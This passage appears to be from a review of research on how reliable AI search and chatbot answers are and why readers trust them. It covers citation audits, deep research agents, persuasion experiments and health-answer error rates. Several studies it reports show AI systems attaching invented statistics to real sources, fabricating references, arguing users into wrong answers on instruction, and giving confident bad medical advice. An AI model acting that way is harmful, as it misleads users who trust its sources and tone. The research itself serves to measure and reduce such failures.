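Still, 11% could be too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, so they counted a claim that rested on a YouTube video as unsupported. If all the claims that might have had such support did have it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Cited weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. And a claim may well be true even if its cited sources don't support it.

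The results depend on the sample as well as the method. Just over half of the searches were about sport, and only 74 of the 7,583 overviews were about health. The health overviews had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8%.

A later audit found much worse results for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for 3,611 HealthBench questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements that the researchers could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

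One audit found support for 94.8% of health claims, while another, by Agnoli and colleagues, found it for 56.7%. Agnoli and colleagues note that their questions were more complex than trending searches, and support did fall somewhat as complexity rose. But they got similar results when they kept only the shorter questions, so length can't fully explain the gap. Their checking program was also strict. In a sample of 100 statements, it found support for 54%, while human coders found it for 67%, but the 56.7% figure already corrects for this.

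The two teams also applied different tests. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required it from the pages cited for the particular statement. A true claim whose supporting link is attached to a different statement passes the first test but fails the second. The rate for everyday health searches probably lies between the two figures, and neither audit can narrow it down much.

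The audits' findings on source quality depend on which search results the cited sources are compared with. Xu and colleagues rated the cited sites as more credible than the first page of ordinary results, but only because of the weaker links at the bottom of the page. Compared with the top three links alone, the overviews' sources were slightly worse. This is consistent with the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, who rated the cited pages as slightly less credible than the top five results.

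Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against physicians' rubrics and found, surprisingly, that the scores were unrelated to whether the citations supported the claims. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. The model may answer mostly from its training and then look for pages that seem to match, or the retrieved pages may not reflect current medical consensus. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a reader who checks the links learns whether the claims have a source, but not much about whether the answer as a whole is good.

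### One side of a debate

An answer can have a source for every statement and still leave out half the argument. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public AI search and deep research systems for both unsourced statements and one-sided answers. It used 168 debate questions and 135 research questions from experts, and its results are as of 27 August 2025.

An answer to a debate question counts as *one-sided* if it lacks either arguments for or arguments against. It is *overconfident* if it is one-sided and its wording also gets the top score for confidence. An *unsupported statement* is a relevant statement that none of the listed sources backs, and *citation accuracy* is the share of citations that point to a source that backs the statement. If an answer makes six relevant statements, one of them unsupported, and three of its seven citations point to sources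 that don't back the statement, then a sixth of its statements are unsupported and its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%.

| System (August 2025) | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
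| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

(For Gemini's citation accuracy, the paper's text gives 40.3% where its table has 50.3%.)

Perplexity's ordinary search was the least balanced of the simpler systems. It gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions, with very confident wording over 90% of the time. The deep research modes used more careful language, but this did not make their answers more balanced. This was clearest in Copilot, whose answers were almost always one-sided but never overconfident.

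The wording of the questions partly explains the one-sided answers. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which calls for only one side. But GPT-5 deep research also gave one-sided answers when questions approached the same debate from opposite sides, so two people with opposing views could each receive a long, well-cited report supporting their view.

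A more serious problem is that the measure counts an answer as balanced if it contains at least one argument on each side, however the experts divide. On a nearly settled question, it would fail an answer that correctly reported the consensus and pass one that gave the fringe equal space. This matters less here because the questions came from ProCon, a website about contentious issues, but a one-sided answer in this test may still accurately reflect expert opinion.

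The figures for unsupported statements also need some caution because a model did the grading, and its verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62 in a check of 100 cases. Perplexity's 97.5% is particularly hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58%. An accurate citation always belongs to a supported statement, so most of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the grader considered irrelevant to the question. The gap between GPT-5 deep research and the others is probably too large to be a grading error, and it shows that a well-sourced report was already possible in 2025.

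### Where deep research reports go wrong

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could examine only the finished reports. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors back through three open-source systems, which ranked first to third among open systems on a leading benchmark in May 2026. These systems split the work among agents, which are copies of one model or different models. Searcher agents condense web pages, and in most designs researcher agents write notes from the results. An orchestrator agent then assembles the final report, sometimes from chapters that another agent has written. Each step can lose a citation or change a claim.

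In Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation. The figure was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. An agent could hallucinate, rely on material that had no citation, leave out the citation, or cite only some of the sources that a sentence needed. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, and about 30% of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator's material contained the claim, but the citation was missing or incomplete. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that did not contain it.

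Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. Errors appeared in 0.9% of the sentences in MS-Agent's summaries and 14.9% of those written by TrajectoryKit's small model. AI-Q's searcher, which wrote a joint summary of all the pages from a search, made errors in 62% of its sentences. Reports of expert opinion have to combine many sources, the task on which these systems made the most errors.

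Two simple fixes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points, to around 70% on a larger set of questions, without making the reports worse. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and the other gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. The tracing covered only 20 questions, and the automatic verdicts matched human ones 76% of the time. Commercial deep research products may fail in different places.

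### Settled science and a doubtful user

*False balance* means presenting a settled question as an open debate. Chatbots often adjust their answers to suit the user, which could lead them to give more false balance to a user who doubts climate change. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found no such effect in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The test collected 135,000 responses on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same and varied the user's accompanying remark from neutral to strongly sceptical. A grading model found almost no false balance at any level of scepticism, but a count of particular phrases detected smaller changes. When the user expressed strong doubt about climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus, without hedging more. Qwen became moderately firmer.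 Mistral barely changed, and an analysis of its internal activity suggests that it hardly distinguished a sceptical user from a neutral one.

The good result has limits. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical, which is the failure people worry about, on the topic where it could do the most harm. In longer conversations about climate, where doubt built up over five turns, Llama stated the basic facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly, so its average firmness hardly changed. The test of longer conversations used few questions, and these models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, may not behave like the much larger ones in popular chatbots.

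Even so, the study is good evidence against the idea that models readily abandon a scientific consensus. It also fits Shao's point about settled, well-documented subjects, since evolution and the causes of climate change are among the most favourable topics for models.

### A field that disagrees

High-temperature superconductivity is a harder case. In 1986 physicists discovered copper-based ceramics, called cuprates, that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than anyone had expected. Physicists still don't agree on why, so an accurate answer about this field has to describe their disagreement.

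In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) had 12 specialists write 67 questions about the cuprates and grade six AI systems' answers without knowing which system wrote each one. One criterion was whether an answer gave several perspectives where the specialists disagree. Four of the systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered from their training and the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a custom system, drew on 1,726 experimental papers that the researchers had collected with the specialists' advice.

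The two systems given the selected papers did best, especially on completeness and evidence, but all six had serious shortcomings. For a question about the evidence for one prominent theory, the specialists listed ten points that a full answer should include, and excerpts from the best answers covered only a few. The prompt for NotebookLM also asked for multiple perspectives, so the papers alone may not explain its lead. The models are now old, but few newer tests have had this many specialists read the answers.

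In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had a model read papers one by one and add up the results. They started with about 180,000 publications on superconductivity since 1950 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. Topic-modelling software and human experts listed nine competing explanations. Guided by 25 examples from experts, GPT-5 mini then scored how strongly each paper supported each explanation, from 0 to 5. It found support for at least one explanation in 5,446 papers.

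The resulting map looks much as a physicist would expect. The older theory, in which vibrations of the crystal pair up the electrons, dominates the early decades. After the discovery of the cuprates, support splits among several rivals. The leading explanation varies by material, and the theory that relies on magnetic fluctuations is linked to neutron scattering, the standard experiment for detecting them. The scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts or changed the temperature. Switching models changed them most, even though all the models came from OpenAI.

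This is impressive, and it suggests that a model can recover much of the structure of a scientific dispute if it works through the literature systematically. But it doesn't prove that the map is right. There is no agreed record of what the field believes to compare it with, and Cheng and colleagues remark that complete consensus was hard to reach even among themselves. The robustness checks used only 50 papers, and scores can be consistent but wrong. The map also counts papers rather than physicists, so a small group that publishes a lot can outweigh a majority that publishes little. Its citation links don't distinguish papers that build on earlier work from papers that dispute it.

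When an ordinary user asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot doesn't read 18,000 papers or work from a list of rival theories supplied by a panel of physicists. That user needs to know whether the chatbot, asked directly, gives a fair account of how far experts agree, and none of these studies measures that.

A simple test would be to ask chatbots how much experts agree on questions where a survey or panel vote has recorded the split, then compare the answers with the record. The DeepTRACE measure comes closest to this, but an answer that only set out both sides would pass whether the experts had split nine to six, like the panel on Supplement A, or ninety-seven to three. Asking readers what they thought the experts believed would also catch answers that imply a consensus without stating one.

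Such a test would need to include other languages, since nearly all this evidence is in English. It would also need to use current models. The newest ones in the certainty experiments were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and companies have since replaced all three.

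## Why do readers believe these answers?

Readers see the wording of an AI answer but not the probabilities behind it, so they have to judge from the text how likely it is to be right. In most experiments people judge this poorly, usually by trusting the answer too much. Length, confident wording and links can all make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate.

### What readers can tell from the text

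*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own. The 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers. Some groups saw answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level. Others saw trivia answers by a small version of GPT-4o. The model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer being right. The reader's confidence was their own estimate, after reading the model's text, of the chance that the answer was right.

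The *calibration gap* is, at its simplest, the reader's confidence minus the model's. If the model gives its answer a 46% chance and the reader gives it 95%, as in an illustration in the paper, the gap is 49 points. But the model can also misjudge its chances, so the researchers compared both figures with actual accuracy. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy:

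$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Measured this way, the calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's.

The *discrimination gap* measures how much better the model is than readers at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is the model's AUC minus the readers' AUC, where an AUC of 0.5 again means chance. A reader who gives every answer a 90% probability of being right has an AUC of 0.5, even if 90% of the answers are right.

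Four invented answers show both gaps:

| Answer | Right? | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | No | 70% | 85% |
| Average | 50% right | 67.5% | 87.5% |

With so few answers, all four can go in one band. The model's confidence is 17.5 points too high and the reader's is 37.5 points too high, so the calibration gap is 20 points. To measure discrimination, we pair each right answer with each wrong one. The model's confidence was higher for the right answer in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. The reader's was higher in two, which gives an AUC of 0.5, so the discrimination gap is 0.25.

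The real discrimination gaps were a little smaller. The three models had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, and their readers had AUCs of 0.59 or 0.60. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models in every case, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident.

The choice of questions may explain part of that overconfidence. The researchers picked questions spread across levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would seem too trusting on these questions. This explanation doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, because someone who is too trusting overall could still be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

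### Length and stated certainty

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Readers were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in the briefest. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra words couldn't have improved the answers either, because the model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation.

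Readers had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". Because readers use hedges to judge answers, it is more harmful that models so often drop hedges when rewriting a text.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments where it already did, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer the model gave a low probability. Both gaps were narrower among these judgments. This was a simulation on existing data, and nobody used a chatbot that worked this way.

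Better-matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. Outside the experiment, a patient who doubted an answer could at least ask a doctor.

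### What links add

Links let readers check an AI answer, but they can also make it look reliable to people who never open them. In audits of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages did not support at least a tenth of the claims.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, some with links and some without. The nine questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Links raised participants' trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones.

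The overall result is strong evidence that the mere presence of links persuades readers. But the effect varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. It was not significant for vaccines or climate change, though links may have had some influence there too, because splitting the sample by topic makes real effects harder to detect.

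The experiment did not measure whether readers took the answer to be expert consensus. The closest measure is the completeness rating, since a reader who thinks an answer to a contested question is complete may not suspect that there is another side.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker version of the same effect. In March 2024, 303 people asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, their own questions and rated their trust in each answer out of 10. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

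Some participants saw random citations, which the researchers had taken from answers to other people's questions. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised the average trust rating by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. The remaining increase of 0.12 or 0.13 points could be due to chance, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that even irrelevant citations increase trust.

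Participants could see a link's address by holding the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. Those who checked reported lower trust, which Ding and colleagues interpret as doubt leading people to check. The data can't show that checking made anyone more sceptical. Even after checking a random citation, people did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

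### When an expert reads the sources

Reading the sources is safer than ignoring them, but it can mislead even experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The doctors answered questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a retrieval system built on Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

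With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was more likely to be right when a source seemed to support its answer. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors saw such support and 65.8% of the others.

When CORA was wrong and doctors had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

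These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A wrong answer that seems to have a source may also be more plausible for other reasons, and a doctor who already finds it plausible may be quicker to see support in the source. Still, these doctors had looked at the evidence and were not simply deferring to CORA. Overall, they accepted its correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right.

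### Laypeople and poor medical advice

Patients have less knowledge to help them recognize a wrong answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and used a language model to generate a second set of answers. Four physicians reviewed the model's answers and judged 44% to have low accuracy. The researchers then recruited 300 laypeople for three experiments that used a mix of doctors' answers, good AI answers and poor AI answers.

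In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet reported high confidence in their guesses. In the second, people who did not know the source rated the poor AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors', and were about equally inclined to follow either.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air around a collapsed lung with a tube. According to the model's answer, the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This answer sounds cautious, but it could lead a patient to consider the wrong operation.

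Readers found the AI answers slightly easier to understand, which might explain these results. Length can't explain them, because the poor AI answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' answers averaged 47.

The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the doctors' answers were brief forum posts, some with typing errors, and a patient would learn more from a consultation. The answers labeled "low accuracy" also included some that the physicians had mostly rated "maybe". But the readers were judging written advice, as people do when they use a chatbot, and they failed to notice which answers the physicians doubted.

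### Models against paid persuaders

In several experiments, researchers have told models to argue for wrong answers. This tests whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one, though ordinary mistakes don't arise this way. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with humans cited here, with 1,242 participants. Some took a ten-question quiz alone. Others took it while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, and this chat partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on the rest. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

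People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. The table shows how accurate the others were.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than the humans did when it argued for correct answers, and misled them more when it argued for wrong ones. Quiz takers still rejected its wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

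Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders, and used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. People went along with Claude more often overall, by nearly eight points, and Liu and colleagues tested how much of that lead several features of the writing could explain. When they considered the features together, only "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", had a clear effect, of about 1.4 points. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

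This is suggestive evidence that confident words persuade. But nobody varied Claude's wording at random, so maximizers may accompany something else that convinces people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek V3 used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

Claude also hedged less than the humans, but hedging did not predict whether people went along. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of "I am not sure" in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. An opening "I am not sure" casts doubt on the whole answer, whereas a count of hedges includes every passing "maybe".

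Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that, as people gained experience. Their acceptance of its wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while their acceptance of its right ones did not change significantly. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before that and 60.5% afterwards.

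### An assistant that is always wrong

That decline is encouraging, but the quiz takers already knew many of the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Students got about half right, no better than guessing.

Participants discussed five questions with an assistant and could then change their answers. The researchers decided in advance whether the assistant would argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the researchers could see whether its record affected how much participants trusted it.

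In an experiment with 128 students and GPT-4.5, the students were not told the correct answers as they went. On the fifth question, the assistant persuaded them 90% of the time if all its earlier answers had been right, and 89% of the time if they had all been wrong.

The fifth question in that experiment was one the participant had felt unsure about. In a larger one with 420 students, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk them into an error. The researchers also assigned people at random to learn the correct answer after each question or not. Among those who had a conversation with the assistant, these percentages switched to the wrong answer:

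| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad assistant when they got feedback. There was no sign that they did so without it, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. People rarely get prompt, clear feedback on a chatbot's answer about a medicine or a contract.

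Some participants in the same experiment got only a one-line message telling them which answer was correct. On the fifth question, the message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the persuasion therefore came from the conversation itself, with its explanations and replies to objections, and not just from deference to an AI.

Conversation can also expose a falsehood. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would reach half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the researchers told the model to argue for day five, it gave up the argument in 54% of conversations. Across the four experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones when people were already confident. The advantage was about 17 points at 90% confidence and about one point at 50%. People usually consult a chatbot about things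 they are unsure of, where true claims have the least advantage.

People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers could not establish that it was the cause.

In the last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all the questions, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants on the first question, before it had a track record, they came to agree with it 83% of the time. Trust in the models seems to start high and fall only when people see evidence of errors.

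These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The models had instructions to persuade, and the first three experiments used students at one university. Participants earned nothing for being right, so they had little reason to resist. The quiz by Liu and colleagues did pay for correct answers, and people still accepted many of the wrong ones, but they risked losing only a small reward, which is much less serious than taking the wrong dose of a drug. These experiments can't show whether a frightened patient would check more carefully or be more eager for a definite answer.

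### Automation bias

People relied too much on advice from automated systems before chatbots existed. Researchers on aviation, medicine and the military have long studied this tendency, called *automation bias*. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced the bias to limited attention. People skip their own checks more often when they have a lot else to think about.

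This is a reasonable explanation for the participants who left nine in ten of the cited answers unchecked. It fits the dermatologists less well, because they examined the sources before changing their minds but misjudged what the sources showed. Reminding busy readers to check might help those who skip the sources more than those who misread them.

Explanations are not a reliable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

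### Too little trust

People can also trust AI too little. Li and Aral showed participants identical text, presented as either AI search or ordinary search results. On average, participants trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they believed AI had produced it. The result for trust did not hold up in one robustness check, but the result for sharing did. Frequent users of AI trusted it more, so the average scepticism may not last as more people use it. Shekar and colleagues similarly found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them.

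Doctors may also ignore good advice from AI. In a 2024 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. One possible reason is that the doctors ignored some of its correct suggestions.

People who say they distrust an assistant sometimes still follow its advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after every question. They rated the assistant that had been wrong on the first four questions only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its advice on the fifth.

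## How often are AI health answers wrong, and who has been harmed?

Published error rates for AI health answers range from zero to 50%. Much of that variation arises because the studies used different kinds of questions, tested older or newer models, and defined errors differently. Few researchers have tracked what people did after getting an answer, and case reports of injuries are even rarer.

### Questions written to provoke mistakes

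About half of chatbots' answers to health questions were problematic in an audit that Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers. An answer was problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance might plausibly get ineffective treatment or be harmed. The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, a total of 49.6%, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

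The researchers wrote prompts that imitated common health searches and familiar misinformation, and that were meant to push the chatbots towards false claims or bad advice. To take an invented example, "Is raw milk safe?" is a neutral question, while "Which benefits of raw milk do doctors ignore?" invites a list of benefits. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they appear in ordinary use. In BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

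Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. Closed questions usually had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus. Open-ended questions probably led to more bad answers because every extra item on a list of treatments is another chance to include one that doesn't work.

Results also varied by topic. On the audit's standardised scale, where lower is better, the chatbots did best on vaccines (−2.57) and cancer (−2.12), worse on stem cells (+1.25), and worst on athletic performance (+3.74) and nutrition (+4.35). Vaccines attract a great deal of misinformation, but experts agree firmly about them and have written about them at length. Shao expects models to be most reliable under those conditions. The evidence on diets and sports supplements is thinner, and much of the online text about them is written to sell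 products.

Overall quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, although Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers and Grok gave more than chance would predict. (The press release credits Grok with 29 highly problematic answers out of 50. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 49 across all five chatbots, so the 29 probably includes the "somewhat" problematic ones.)

Nearly all the answers sounded confident, with few caveats. Only Meta AI refused any questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

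The companies have replaced all these models since February 2025, some of them several times. The audit is good evidence that popular chatbots could be led into giving bad health advice at that time, and that users could not tell from the tone that the advice was bad. However, it does not reliably show how often someone asking a plain question today gets a dangerous answer.

### Questions that patients ask

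Draelos and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by testing four chatbots on 222 patient questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). Claude had the lowest rate, and GPT-4o and Llama the highest. A broader category of "problematic" answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Without prompts designed to cause trouble, the problematic share was lower than the half Tiller found but still large, and only a minority of the problematic answers were unsafe. The models tested are now out of date.

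*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, an August 2026 study, reports the Draelos figures by model. It also tested newer chatbots on rosacea, a common skin condition, and measured how many of the references in their answers were fabricated. The rates ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly avoided fabricating references by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions.

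The most encouraging result dates from November 2026, when *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported that none of 44 chatbot answers about injuries to a cartilage structure in the wrist met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. Eight answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors.

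Each chatbot answered only 11 questions, though. A chatbot that made errors in a fifth of its answers would still answer all 11 without a mistake about 9% of the time. A wrist injury is also less dangerous than chest pain, so the absence of harmful advice here is weak evidence about emergencies.

### Pregnancy and baby care

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google to find information about pregnancy, but only 42% reported checking what they found with their doctors. Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care through Google on 8 and 9 April 2025. Of these, 1,037 were real search queries and 471 were reworded versions of real queries.

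Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the questions. For 322 of them, it also showed a featured snippet, a passage copied from a single web page, so the researchers could compare two direct answers to the same question on the same screen. The answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of the pairs. In 18.7% the numbers didn't match, and the other 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or which babies the advice applied to.

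Questions beginning with "when" had the highest rate of mismatched numbers, at 57.4% of pairs. The disagreements included whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which position they should sleep in, and how long baby acne lasts.

This audit measured how often AI Overviews and snippets were inconsistent, not how often either was medically wrong. If the two give different ages for starting a food, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but Hu and colleagues did not determine which. The inconsistency rate does show that a parent who read only the top box would often miss a conflicting answer further down.

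Only 11% of the overviews suggested consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this a critical lack, although they concede that nobody has established which questions need such advice. A question about taking a medicine during pregnancy does, but one about when babies get their first teeth hardly does. The 11% figure covers all 1,508 questions, so it can't show whether the advice appeared where it was needed.

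Some findings were better. Nearly 97% of the overviews were highly relevant to the question. For 118 questions, the researchers compared neutral wording with versions that asked whether something was "safe" or "unsafe", and found no evidence that the overviews leaned towards the user's wording. Google also generated 157 overviews that it hid from users. These were less relevant than the visible ones and often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content, so its filters were catching at least some of the worst answers.

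### Harm from what an answer leaves out

An accurate answer can still hurt someone if it leaves out a test or treatment they need. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark that counts these omissions as well as harmful recommendations. They released an updated version with newer models in July 2026.

The benchmark has 100 cases, which the researchers adapted from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. For each case they drew up a long list of things a doctor might do, 4,249 in all. Three physicians then independently scored every action from 1 to 9, according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms. The score determines what counts as an error:

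| Experts' score for an action | The answer makes an error if it | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaves the action out | Severe |
| 8 | leaves the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | leaves the action out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | (no error either way) | None |
| 3 | recommends the action | Mild |
| 2 | recommends the action | Moderate |
| 1 | recommends the action | Severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In a simplified example about an uncomplicated urinary infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission, meaning a harmful recommendation.

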